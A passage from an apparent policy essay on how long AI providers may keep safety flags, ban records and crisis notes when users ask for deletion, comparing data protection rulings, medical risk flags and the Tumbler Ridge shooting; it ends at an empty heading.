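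How long strikes last affects whom the platform bans. Someone who breaks a rule every five months never has more than one active strike if strikes expire after 90 days, but can have three at once if they last a year. A short period therefore works best against people who break many rules in quick succession, such as spammers. It would be less suitable for the man who described an attack, because he might write nothing alarming for months before acting.

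Platforms usually tell users about a strike and let them appeal. Users get no such notice of a classifier's score, yet Anthropic may keep one for seven years, about 28 times as long as a YouTube strike counts towards a ban. The comparison isn't exact, because the platform may still store a record of a strike after it expires.

Bans can also become less permanent. In October 2025, YouTube began letting some people apply for a new channel a year after it closed their old one.

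### The Digital Services Act

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to suspend users who frequently post "manifestly illegal" content, meaning content that is obviously illegal without detailed analysis. The platform must warn users before suspending them. The suspension must last for a reasonable period, and the platform's terms must explain how it decides on the length. The Act exempts small companies from many of its rules.

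The platform must consider each case individually, taking into account how many illegal items the user posted in a given period, what share of the user's posts they made up, how serious they were and, if it can tell, what the user intended.

An AI company could use the share of a user's conversations that are flagged, rather than the number, to avoid penalising people just for using its assistant a lot. Suppose the software wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless conversations. Someone with 5,000 conversations a year would get about five flags and someone with 100 would probably get none, but the expected share is the same. The company needs only the number of conversations to calculate this share, not their text. This wouldn't help the novelist much, because she has so many conversations about murder that a high share of them would be flagged too.

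Article 17 requires a platform that suspends or closes an account to tell the user which facts and rule it relied on, whether it used software to reach the decision, and how to challenge it. The same duty applies when a platform makes a user's posts less visible, including by hiding them from other people without the user's knowledge ("shadow banning").

Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision isn't binding, or go to court.

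Articles 20 and 23 apply to services that distribute users' content to the public, so they probably don't cover private conversations with an AI assistant. An AI company could still adopt similar rules. If it gave the novelist six months to appeal, it would need to keep the flagged murder scene for that long so its staff could review it, unless she asked for deletion instead of an appeal.

### The Finnish decision on a banned device

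In February 2021, a man in Finland complained that a social media app had deleted his account but kept a record that he had used it. The company was based in Berlin, so the Berlin data protection authority led the investigation and drafted the decision. Finland's authority rejected the complaint on 15 January 2025, because under the GDPR the authority that receives a complaint issues any rejection. The Office of the Data Protection Ombudsman's *Decision on the data subject’s right to erasure* (2025) doesn't name the app.

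The app recognised users by an ID it created from data about their device. If a user breached its terms, it could restrict their account for one to seven days or block them permanently, though in practice a "permanent" block lasted 18 months.

During those 18 months, the company kept the user's ID and device identifiers. It also recorded the reason for the ban, its length, whether a person or software had imposed it, who had opened the case, and whether the user had been a moderator or had a previous ban. The list of stored data doesn't include messages, but it does include a field for "further details in the case".

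One of the device identifiers was a hash, a code that software calculates from another piece of data. The same device always produces the same code, so the app can detect when someone tries to open a new account on a banned phone. Recovering the original identifier from the code is meant to be very difficult.

The authority considered whether the company still needed the hash. The company had collected the device data to provide its service, which it no longer did for this user, but the authority accepted that keeping him from returning was a compatible new purpose. Someone who breaks an app's terms can reasonably expect the company to use account data to enforce a ban, and hashing gave the data some protection.

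A banned user could get around the block with another phone. The authority still considered the method effective, because needing another device generally stops people from opening a new account. It also found no milder method. Storing login or contact details, for example, would have required more information about the user.

Finally, the authority weighed the company's interest against the user's privacy and decided in the company's favour, particularly because the company had kept so little data in a usable form. The user had not described any personal circumstances that would justify erasure, so the authority dismissed his complaint. He could appeal to the Administrative Court of Eastern Finland.

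The decision strongly supports keeping a minimal ban record, but it has some weaknesses. The authority praised the company for storing only the hash of the device identifier, yet the company's own list for iPhones seems to include the original identifier too. For Android phones, the company lists two identifiers and doesn't say that either is hashed.

The decision also gives little guidance on how long a company can keep a ban record. The company had deleted the account in January 2021, so the 18 months had ended long before the authority ruled. Both authorities assumed the data were gone, and they couldn't check because the user had not supplied his ID. The decision gives no reason why 18 months would be necessary instead of six.

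### A gym that kept data longer than its bans

Norway's data protection authority was much stricter about time in a case against SATS, a chain of gyms. In February 2019, SATS banned one member for a year for threatening its staff, and that October it banned another for two years. Both members asked SATS to delete all their data.

According to an internal policy, SATS deleted most information about banned members, including reports of what they had done. It kept their name, date of birth and photo for 60 months and marked them as "excluded".

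Datatilsynet (2023), Norway's data protection authority, decided that a gym can keep a banned member's name, date of birth and photo for as long as the ban lasts, even if the member asks for erasure. Staff need these details to recognise the person at the door. The ban doesn't justify keeping them after it ends, or keeping other data such as training logs or letters.

SATS had done both. It erased the first member's name, date of birth and photo only in November 2021, about 20 months after the ban had ended. It had told the second member that it would delete everything else within 30 days, but it kept the training logs, address, telephone number and email for two years. In both cases it deleted the data only after the authority began asking questions. This is common in erasure disputes. In the cross-border cases Mantelero reviewed, companies often complied once a regulator started investigating.

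SATS first said it stored the data to keep banned members out during the ban. After learning that it might be fined, it said the real purpose was broader and continued after the ban ended. Datatilsynet refused to accept a purpose that SATS had widened during the investigation. It added that a company might sometimes need to keep data longer, for example to defend a lawsuit, but that this wouldn't apply to every banned member.

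Datatilsynet called 60 months "an extraordinarily long period", which only very exceptional circumstances could justify. It wanted SATS to set criteria for how long to keep each banned member's data and to tell members those criteria in advance. SATS had not published the 60-month rule. In its privacy policy, SATS said only that it kept data for as long as necessary, which Datatilsynet found too vague for members to work out what would happen to their data.

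OpenAI could face the same criticism in Europe, since it publishes no fixed period for its safety summaries or its data on banned accounts.

The fine was 10 million Norwegian kroner, or about €850,000, according to the EDPB's *The Norwegian SA imposes fine on SATS for violating several provisions* (2023). The fine also covered other breaches, including poor handling of requests for access, so the amount doesn't show how seriously the authority took the ban records alone. PPC Land's *Norway forces SATS to let gym members object to check-in photos* (2026) reports that the authority reprimanded SATS again in July 2026, but did not fine it again, after 26 more complaints. The reprimand was for telling members they had no right to object to photos taken at check-in.

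SATS's policy of deleting reports of bad behaviour protected members' privacy, but it left the company with only the word "excluded" and no record of why. If the member banned for threats had disputed the ban three years later, SATS might have had no evidence to consider. This is less of a problem once bans and their associated data expire together.

### Hidden blocking at Vinted

Vinted, a Lithuanian marketplace for second-hand clothes, used to hide some users it suspected of breaking its rules before it banned them. According to a ruling by Lithuania's highest administrative court (Lietuvos vyriausiasis administracinis teismas, 2025), a hidden user could still see their own items, comments and private messages, but ordinary members couldn't. Other hidden users could also see them, which made the hiding harder to notice. Vinted also restricted hidden users' purchases and monitored visits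 to its site so that it could hide their other accounts.

Vinted hoped that these users would get bored and leave. After up to 30 days, it banned those who remained. It told them about the ban, but not that it had already been hiding them.

One complainant in France had sold three items when Vinted blocked her account. In January 2021, she asked the company to delete the account, since she saw no point in leaving her bank details on a site she couldn't use. Vinted refused the next day because she had not cited any of the GDPR's grounds for erasure. In July 2022, Vinted told the Lithuanian regulator that it had also hidden her account.

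The regulator found the hidden blocking unlawful because users couldn't reasonably expect it, Vinted could have protected other members in less intrusive ways, and the harm to the blocked user was disproportionate. In July 2024, it fined Vinted €2,385,276 for this and other breaches, as announced in the State Data Protection Inspectorate's *A company operating an online second-hand clothing trading and exchange platform* (2024).

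One of the other breaches resulted from deletion. A user had asked Vinted for a copy of his data. In January 2022, while his complaint to the regulator was pending, the company deleted his account and correspondence on its normal schedule. It then couldn't prove how it had dealt with his request. An AI company could have the same problem if it erased a disputed flag before a regulator finished examining the complaint.

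Vinted challenged the regulator's findings, but a lower court dismissed its case in May 2025. LRT's *Vinted improperly handled personal data, Lithuanian court rules* (2025) reports that the company no longer used these blocking measures and that its separate challenge to the fine was on hold.

The dispute then reached Lithuania's highest administrative court, which in November 2025 asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the law and has suspended the case until it receives an answer. The ruling will affect many people because this is the model case for a group of 54 similar ones, according to the Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania's *In a model case concerning the processing of personal data by “Vinted”* (2026). The Court of Justice published the questions in February 2026, according to MLex's *Lithuanian data protection questions in Vinted case published by ECJ* (2026).

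Vinted's privacy policy said the company used data to enforce bans, but it didn't mention hidden bans. The Lithuanian court asked whether such a general statement is enough, or whether the company must tell each user. It also asked whether Vinted could rely on an exception that lets companies stay silent when informing someone would seriously impair the purpose of using that person's data.

The answers could affect how AI companies use safety records. If a safety summary makes ChatGPT more cautious, the user may not realise that an old conversation is the reason. This is milder than making someone invisible, and OpenAI describes the summaries publicly. But if the Court of Justice decides that users must be told individually, a general description on a website might not be enough.

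#### A later decision in Vinted's favour

Lithuania's data protection regulator decided a case about a user whom Vinted had banned rather than hidden from other users (Valstybinė duomenų apsaugos inspekcija, 2026). Vinted first banned him in January 2022. He opened a second account, which Vinted banned six weeks later, in mid-March. Three days after the second ban, he asked the company to erase all his data, and it refused the same day.

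The regulator agreed that Vinted could keep the data, which Vinted needed to enforce the ban and to defend itself if the user disputed a payment. But it found that Vinted's reply to the erasure request broke the law. Vinted told the user that his request didn't meet the conditions for erasure, as if he had to find the right ground. It should have explained that it had considered all the possible grounds itself. It also mentioned only the ban, although it was using his data for at least three other purposes. Without knowing those purposes, he couldn't properly decide whether to complain. The regulator did not fine Vinted again, because the 2024 fine had covered similar breaches.

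Vinted kept 51 kinds of data about banned users for three months from the start of the ban, arguing that it needed all of them to prevent people from registering again. The regulator accepted this without explaining why fewer would not have been enough, whereas Norway's authority allowed SATS to keep only three kinds. The short retention period may have made the larger amount of data easier to accept. An AI company would still take a risk by relying on this decision to justify keeping a banned user's conversations, since neither the Finnish nor the Norwegian reasoning supports keeping so much data.

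The case also shows that bans are hard to enforce without a way to recognise people. This user returned within six weeks, possibly to buy or sell clothes rather than to plan violence.

### Material the law requires companies to keep

For some illegal content, the law overrides both the user's wishes and the company's normal deletion schedule. When US companies become aware of child sexual abuse material, they must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. Since 2024, they have had to preserve the contents of each report for a year, up from 90 days. They must store the material securely and limit which employees can open it.

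A 2021 EU regulation sets a similar rule for terrorist content. A service that removes such content because of an official order, or through measures it is required to take, must preserve the content and related data for six months. The service can use them only for appeals and complaints, or to help prevent, investigate or prosecute terrorist offences. A court or other authority can require it to keep them longer if they are needed for a particular case.

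These laws require companies to preserve the content itself, because police and judges need to see what someone posted. A hash could help a platform find another copy of an image, but a court couldn't use the hash alone to decide whether the image was illegal.

Neither law would cover most of the conversations in a safety record. The EU rule applies to material that a service makes available to the public, so it would not normally cover the man's private description of an attack. The novelist's murder scenes and the woman's messages about suicide would fall outside both laws. An AI company couldn't use these laws to justify keeping every worrying chat, though it could copy their limits on time, purpose and access.

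### Recognising a person and judging intent

The Finnish and Norwegian decisions let a company keep the few details it needs to recognise a banned user, such as a device identifier, for the length of the ban, even if the user asks for erasure. But a reviewer can't tell from an identifier whether the ban was justified or whether the user is still dangerous. If the man appeals, the reviewer has to read his conversation to see whether he was describing a real plan or a scene from a film. The provider therefore has a reason to keep the relevant part of the conversation until the appeal is over and the identifier until the ban ends, but it would need another reason to keep both for the same length of time.

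The provider could store a hash of the man's phone number instead of the number itself. Someone who obtained the hash could still recover the number, because there are few enough possible phone numbers for a computer to hash them all and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation would prevent this as long as nobody steals the key.

Even a well-protected identifier can point to the wrong person after a while. Phone companies give old numbers to new customers, and people sell their phones or pass them on to relatives. If the man's ban record never expired, it could eventually block someone who has never met him. An expiry date reduces this risk, and so does an appeal that lets the new owner of the number explain.

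The novelist and the woman who wrote about suicide are not banned, so the provider has no need to recognise them when they sign up. A reviewer needs to read the novelist's murder scene to clear her flag, but has no need for it afterwards. The other woman's record could help the assistant respond to another crisis only if it described something about the earlier one. Decisions that let a company keep a scrambled device identifier or a name and photo do little to justify keeping such a description.

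## Clinical records: kept, but corrected, restricted and audited

Hospitals and doctors keep detailed descriptions of people's crises, often for many years. Patients generally can't have these records erased, but they can ask for mistakes to be corrected and add their own account. Hospitals also limit who may read the records and log who does. Some files carry a warning that the patient may be violent or suicidal. These warnings are medicine's closest equivalent to an AI company's safety records, and researchers have studied how accurate they are, whom they affect and whether they help.

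### Why patients can't delete their records

A doctor who wants to prescribe penicillin needs to know whether the patient has ever reacted badly to it, even years ago at another hospital. The file also records what earlier doctors knew and did, which matters if the patient complains or sues.

In Europe, hospitals can rely on the GDPR's exception for care by professionals bound by confidentiality. Suppose a doctor diagnoses depression, and a specialist later finds that the patient has a thyroid disorder instead. The hospital should correct the diagnosis, but it would normally keep the original, marked as mistaken, because it explains why the patient took antidepressants for six months. If the file is incomplete, the patient can have a statement added.

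England has a national schedule for how long to keep health records. Most adult records are kept for eight years, according to *Updated guidance on medical records management and retention* from the MDU, which defends doctors in legal disputes. Children's records are kept until the patient's 25th birthday, or the 26th if they were 17 when treatment ended, and family doctors' records until ten years after the patient's death.

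These are minimum periods, but the British Medical Association's *Retention of health records* warns that the GDPR forbids keeping data longer than necessary. For dead patients' records, the schedule, *Appendix II*, tells staff to review the file after ten years and destroy it if nobody needs it. An electronic system can keep a stub to prove the file was destroyed.

A hospital keeps a diagnosis together with the notes and test results behind it, so a later doctor can check whether the diagnosis was sound. Anthropic, by contrast, may keep a flagged chat's score after deleting the text.

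### Correction in the United States

The privacy rules under HIPAA, the main US law on health records, let patients ask a hospital to amend their records. The hospital has 60 days to respond and can extend this once by 30 days. It can refuse if the entry is accurate and complete, or if another organisation wrote it and is still available to correct it.

If the hospital agrees to a patient's correction, it must at least attach the correction to the entry or link the two, and tell those who may rely on the old version. It doesn't have to delete anything. If it refuses, it must explain why in writing, and the patient can submit a statement of disagreement. The hospital can reply in writing, but it must include a record of the dispute whenever it later discloses the entry.

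A statement of disagreement would help the novelist if the provider insisted on keeping her flag, because anyone who saw "violent content" would also see that she writes crime fiction. But it is a poor substitute for deletion if a reviewer has already cleared the flag. The mistaken diagnosis explains a treatment that the patient received, whereas a cleared flag may never have led to anything that needs explaining.

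### Opening a restricted record in an emergency

Hospitals often restrict the most sensitive notes to the staff treating the patient. They also need a way to override the restriction, for example when an unconscious woman arrives in an emergency department and only her psychiatric team can normally open her notes. Hospitals call this override "breaking the glass", after the pane over a fire alarm.

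1. The emergency doctor tries to open the notes, and the software blocks access and warns that they are restricted.
2. The doctor chooses or types a reason, such as a suspected overdose, and may have to enter a password again.
3. The software opens the notes, often for a limited time.
4. It records who opened them, when, and the reason given.
5. A privacy officer checks afterwards whether the doctor was treating her. A doctor who was merely curious can face disciplinary action.

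The doctor doesn't need permission, because waiting for it could kill the patient. The safeguard is the check afterwards, which works only if somebody reads the log.

An AI provider could similarly lock the record of the woman who wrote about suicide and open it only if a new conversation raised a serious concern. OpenAI already uses its safety summaries only under a similar condition. But software decides whether the condition has been met, and it could be wrong about thousands of users before anyone noticed. The provider would need to check a sample of these decisions, as a privacy officer checks doctors' reasons.

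### Australia's deletable record

Australians can delete their My Health Record, a national online file to which doctors, hospitals and pharmacies upload summaries, prescriptions and test results. In 2018, the government was preparing to create one for everyone who didn't opt out. Under the law at the time, the government would have kept a cancelled record for 30 years after the person's death. That November, after public criticism, parliament changed the law so that cancelling a record permanently deletes it, including any backups.

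Patients can also remove single documents or restrict them with a code. A doctor can override the code if there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety and it isn't practical to get consent. The override lasts up to five days and appears in an access history that the patient can read. It doesn't restore documents the patient has removed. Australia has therefore accepted that a doctor may lack useful information because the patient removed it.

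About 2.5 million people, roughly one in ten, opted out before the government created the remaining records in 2019. That figure does not include people who deleted a record later.

Doctors and hospitals keep their own files, so a patient who deletes a My Health Record deletes only the shared copy. My Health Record is therefore a limited precedent for full deletion. An AI company could similarly keep a separate record under stricter rules while letting users delete everything the assistant can use.

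### Warnings about violent patients

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. Its staff can attach a flag that appears whenever anyone opens a patient's record, at any VA site. *Managing Risk and Care* (2025) describes three national flags, for violent or disruptive behaviour, high risk of suicide, and risk of wandering off or going missing. Some hospitals add their own.

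Under the November 2023 rules in the Veterans Health Administration's *Directives*, staff can flag a patient's record only if they need the information when they first deal with the patient and the danger outweighs the loss of privacy. Each flag includes a short explanation, such as "previous assaultive threats to staff", and may suggest what to do. Staff must review each flag at least every two years, and the patient can ask them to change or remove it.

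The VA had about 20,000 active flags in November 2025 but no central figures on how often staff remove them, so nobody can tell whether the reviews lead to removals or merely renew old flags.

Flags can also come to be used for things other than danger. The revision history of the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Patient Record Flags (PRF) User Guide* (2019) mentions one added in 2013 that reads "URGENT ADDRESS AS FEMALE". This flag may have spared some patients the embarrassment of being addressed wrongly, but it could also reveal something very private to everyone who opened the file.

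Under the policy that the 2023 rules replaced, a committee at each hospital decided on flags for violence after a threat assessment. A senior clinician led the committee, which included VA police and a patient advocate. Inspectors visited 29 facilities in 2016 and 2017 and checked 1,025 records of patients involved in disruptive incidents. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Management of Disruptive and Violent Behavior in Veterans Health Administration Facilities* (2018) reports that most flags had been reviewed on time. But at 39% of facilities with a committee, the patient advocate attended fewer than half of its meetings.

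The inspectors found no evidence in 27% of records that staff had told the patient about the flag, and none in 49% that staff had explained the right to request a change. Many patients may therefore not have known that they could appeal.

The VA responded by sending fewer notices. Staff had reported that some patients became more aggressive after receiving a letter and blamed whoever had signed it. The official in charge advised hospitals to notify patients routinely only when also restricting their care, for instance by requiring a police escort. The VA Office of Inspector General agreed, but even among the 67 new restrictions in its sample, it found no evidence in 25% of cases that staff had told the patient how to challenge the decision.

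This is a serious argument against always telling people about a safety record, but it applies less to AI companies because their reviewers never meet the user and don't have to sign their names.

### Warnings about suicide

The VA reviews its suicide flags every 90 days, much more often than its violence flags. A clinician refers the patient to the hospital's suicide prevention coordinator, who decides whether to set a flag and asks the people treating the patient to review the care plan. Staff remove the flag once the acute danger has passed, but there is no fixed limit on how long it can stay.

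*Suicide Mortality Among Veterans Health Administration Care Recipients* follows 47,015 veterans who received a new suicide flag between 2014 and 2016. About 40% had a documented suicide attempt in the 30 days before the flag, and a similar share had been admitted to a psychiatric ward. In the year after the flag, 316 died by suicide, a rate of 682 per 100,000 person-years and about 21 times the rate among VA patients without a flag. Still, more than 99% of the flagged veterans did not die by suicide that year.

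The rate was highest in the first month, at 2,058 per 100,000 person-years. The study's totals imply a rate of about 430 in the last three months of the year, roughly a fifth of the first-month rate but still more than ten times the rate for patients without a flag.

These figures support both keeping and deleting the record of the woman who wrote about suicide a year ago. A crisis can remain informative for at least a year, but it becomes much less so after the first few months. The figures probably overstate her risk, because many of the veterans had just attempted suicide or been in hospital, while she had only written to an assistant.

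Patients could still be in danger after staff removed their flags. Among 41,251 veterans whose flags had been removed, the suicide rate in the following year was 408 per 100,000 person-years. Staff may have removed some flags too early, or the patients may have had a lasting risk that a short-term flag could not capture. If staff kept every flag longer, more of these patients would still have had one when they died, but clinicians would also get more warnings and ignore more of them.

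Since 2020, the VA has required coordinators to document why a patient's risk has fallen before they remove a flag, and then to contact the patient every month for a year. Similarly, when a safety summary expires, an AI provider could delete it and still make help easy to find for everyone, which requires no record of who was once in crisis.

Staff reviewed the flags less regularly than the rule requires. Within 100 days of a flag, they had renewed 54% of flags and removed 4%, but had recorded no further action on 41%. If a health service with a coordinator at each hospital falls behind, an AI company's reviewers probably will too. Automatic expiry would then protect users' privacy better than a promise to review.

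#### Whether the flags save lives

The study of suicide flags can't show whether the flags help. Flagged veterans died more often because clinicians had flagged the people in most danger. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare flagged veterans with unflagged patients at equal risk.

The evidence is better for REACH VET, a VA programme that uses a model to calculate each patient's risk from their health records and selects the 0.1% at highest risk at each facility. A coordinator then alerts the patient's clinician, who reconsiders the treatment and contacts the patient, as *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* explains.

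*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* gives averages for five months in 2018. Each month, the model selected about 6,276 patients, of whom 3.4 died by suicide that month. This is a rate of about 650 deaths per 100,000 a year, close to the rate among veterans whom coordinators flagged. But about 179 VA patients died by suicide each month, so roughly 98% of the deaths were among people the model hadn't selected. The model was more useful for predicting suicide attempts, as about 5% of the selected patients attempted or died by suicide within the month.

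*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025) reports that an earlier evaluation found the programme reduced nonfatal suicide attempts but had no association with deaths by suicide. That evaluation analysed deaths over only about six months, which may have been too short to detect a difference in such a rare outcome.

The reduction in attempts is the best evidence here that a record of risk can help people. It came from a programme in which clinicians contacted patients they knew and offered them more care. An AI company that kept similar scores but used them only to make its assistant more cautious couldn't assume the same benefit.

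### Whether warnings prevent violence

The most impressive result on violence comes from one hospital that selected 48 repeatedly violent patients and began a programme to manage their visits, including warnings in their records. From the 12 months before the programme to the 12 months after, violent incidents fell by 91.6% and visits by 42.2%, according to *Preventing Violence against Healthcare Workers in Hospital Settings*, a systematic review. Incidents per visit fell by about 85%.

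The programme may well have worked, but the study had no comparison group. The hospital chose these patients because they had been unusually violent, and people chosen after an unusually bad year often have a better one next, even without intervention. Visits could also have fallen because some patients stopped seeking care they needed. Because the programme combined several measures, the result doesn't show what a warning alone would have achieved.

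The review also describes a screening tool that identified 71% of the patients most at risk of committing violence and correctly cleared 94% of the others. The high-risk patients were therefore about 12 times as likely to be flagged as the others. If one patient in 100 were violent, only about 11% of the tool's warnings would be correct.

*Hazard Flagging as a Risk Mitigation Strategy* examines 502 reports of violence that paramedics filed over 13 months. In 99 cases, supervisors attached a hazard flag to a person, an address or a phone number. The odds of violence on later calls were about six times as high when there was a flag. This suggests that supervisors were good at recognising who might be violent again, but not that the flags prevented violence. Paramedics who expect violence may also be more likely to report it.

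The supervisors were judging documented incidents, and they left about 80% of the reports unflagged, sometimes because the location was unsuitable. An AI provider that flags the man who described an attack may have only his words as evidence, with no earlier violence to consider.

Emergency nurses interviewed for *Qualitative Perspectives of Emergency Nurses on Electronic Health Record Behavioral Flags* found flags useful as a warning but doubted that they reduced violence. They said that long, complicated paperwork and a lack of follow-up from managers discouraged them from reporting incidents. Whether a patient is flagged may therefore depend on whether a nurse had time to fill in the form, as well as on what the patient did.

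### Who gets flagged

Several US studies have found that hospitals flag Black patients more often than White patients. *Prevalence of Behavioral Flags in the Electronic Health Record* (Agarwal, Seeburger and colleagues, 2023) studied about 196,000 patients at three emergency departments in Philadelphia, where any nurse, doctor or technician could set a flag. Staff had flagged 4.0 of every 1,000 Black patients and 2.4 of every 1,000 White patients. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, sex, hospital and time of visit, the rate for Black patients was 2.5 times the rate for White patients.

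Among flagged patients, Black patients waited longer to see a clinician (a median of 42 minutes, compared with 33) and more often had no scans or X-rays (63% of visits, compared with 56%). The study doesn't show what each patient had done, so it can't separate bias from differences in patients' behaviour or reasons for coming to hospital.

A separate analysis of the same data covered 881 people who had visited more than 18 times in three years. Staff had flagged 178 per 1,000 of them, about 50 times the rate among other patients. These patients often have complex needs, but they also gave staff many more chances to set a flag. Heavy users of an AI assistant similarly have more chances to be flagged.

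*Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* (Foltz, Badolato and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,121 mental health visits to a children's emergency department. Social workers asked set questions about aggression, then used their own judgment to rate the risk as low, moderate or high. They rated 19.8% of assessed Black patients as high risk, compared with 9.8% of White patients. After adjusting for age, sex and insurance, Black patients had 1.7 times the odds of a high-risk rating that White patients had. Hispanic patients had lower odds than White patients.

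The researchers then looked at patients whose forms showed a history of violence but no other aggressive behaviour. Social workers rated 72 of 222 Black patients as high risk, but only 3 of 28 White patients, so the odds of a high-risk rating were four times as high for Black patients. This is stronger evidence of unequal treatment than the overall difference because these patients had similar answers on the form. But with only three White patients in the high-risk group, the true ratio could be anywhere from just over 1 to almost 14.

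At this hospital, a high-risk alert stayed in the child's record even if a social worker later rated the risk as low. A child could return years later with an alert that the hospital's staff no longer believed. Agarwal and colleagues suggest having a team approve new alerts and removing them after a set time, such as a year.

A behavioral flag may describe someone other than the patient. *Inequities in the Application of Behavioral Flags for Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (Edwell, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across 55,865 hospital encounters, staff flagged Black children more often, particularly those under eight. The researchers suggest that staff may be reacting to the families as well as the children.

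AI companies have a similar problem when several people share an account. If a teenager types a threat on a parent's laptop, the company could flag the parent. A company usually can't see a user's race, but it can see how they write, so it should test whether its software mistakenly flags some dialects or languages more often than others.

### What a clinician has and an AI provider lacks

A clinician can examine the patient, ask what they meant and speak to relatives, while an AI provider has only text, often from someone whose identity it hasn't verified. The VA's suicide flag usually follows a face-to-face assessment, and often a suicide attempt. A provider might have only one message from an account under a false name, and that message could be a confession, a joke or a line from a play.

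Clinicians also have a duty of care, so a suicide flag obliges VA staff to review the patient's treatment and stay in contact. Keeping a note about the woman's crisis doesn't oblige an AI provider to treat her. Doctors are also bound by professional secrecy, which is one reason the law lets them keep records that patients can't erase. An AI company's reviewers aren't bound as her doctors would be, though they may have signed confidentiality agreements.

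The VA also can't refuse to treat a violent patient. It introduced flags partly so that staff could safely care for people whom hospitals might once have turned away. But an AI company can close an account, so the novelist could lose a tool she relies on for work because of a mistaken flag.

Still, an AI provider could adopt several of medicine's rules. It could require a written reason for each flag, attach the user's reply, log every access and set a review date. The VA's two tests would also suit a ban record, which the provider needs when someone tries to open a new account. It is harder to argue that an assistant needs a record of the woman's crisis every time she opens a conversation.

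If the provider copied the VA's 90-day reviews, it would have reconsidered her record four times by now. But VA staff base each review on a new assessment of the patient, and the provider has nobody to examine her. If she hasn't mentioned suicide again, the provider can't tell whether she has recovered or just stopped confiding in the assistant.

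## The argument for an exemption

If deletion erased everything, a provider would have no ban record, no flag and no note of an earlier crisis once a user asked for erasure. Supporters of an exemption think this would put people in danger. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some serious dangers show only across conversations.
2. People who mean harm have the strongest reason to delete.
3. A provider that holds the record will act better than one that does not.
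4. No less intrusive means would do as well.

The argument might justify keeping a ban record but not a conversation, because its premises may not hold for every kind of safety record. A mass shooting in Canada in February 2026 is a good test of the argument, because OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT about eight months earlier.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police, because reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

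On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack wounded 27 other people, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police with information about the attacker's banned account. The company did not discover her second account until her name became public, and it then reported that account to the police too. OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return had missed her. In April, the public still did not know what she had written in the second account, or when, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026).

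#### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, made several commitments in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. OpenAI would keep improving its criteria for referrals to the police, set up direct contacts with Canadian police forces, and direct users in distress to local help. It would also get better at detecting banned users who return, prioritizing the most dangerous, and periodically reassess how readily its software flags possible violence.

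The company had already relaxed its referral criteria with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to consider it imminent. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, later apologised to the community for not alerting the police.

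In April, OpenAI added that when it bans someone for a serious violation, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

#### Lawsuits

In March, Fortune (2026) reported the first lawsuit, which was filed in British Columbia. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the attacker was using ChatGPT to plan a mass killing. The families of seven other victims sued in April. On 2 September, students, teachers and others who had been at the school filed 30 more complaints in federal court in San Francisco.

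The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the threat credible and recommended telling the RCMP. According to the September complaints, Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and denied that public relations had influenced such decisions. In the remarks Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say whether the investigators recommended a referral. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that OpenAI confirmed its staff had considered one.

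OpenAI asked the US court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general nevertheless announced on 21 September that the province was suing OpenAI in California (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026). The premier had earlier accused the company of walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

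#### The Canadian bill

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. A parliamentary committee was still considering the bill in early December, and the minister responsible had cited Tumbler Ridge to defend it, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

Under the bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expressed suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously hurt someone else. It would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a person straight away.

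Companies would also have to publish any procedures they have for alerting the police and how often they alert them, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. The bill doesn't list alerting the police among chatbot companies' duties, though the government's new regulator could add measures. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

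The bill contains few rules about deletion. Social networks that block content inciting violence would have to preserve it for a year and then destroy it, unless a court order or a police demand required them to keep it longer. The bill's chatbot duties include no equivalent rule. But every company the bill covers would have to keep the records needed to check its compliance, which might include evidence that a chatbot had interrupted a dangerous conversation. The bill doesn't specify whether a user could have that evidence erased. Geist (2026) notes in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill leaves dozens of important issues to later regulations.

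#### Did deletion matter?

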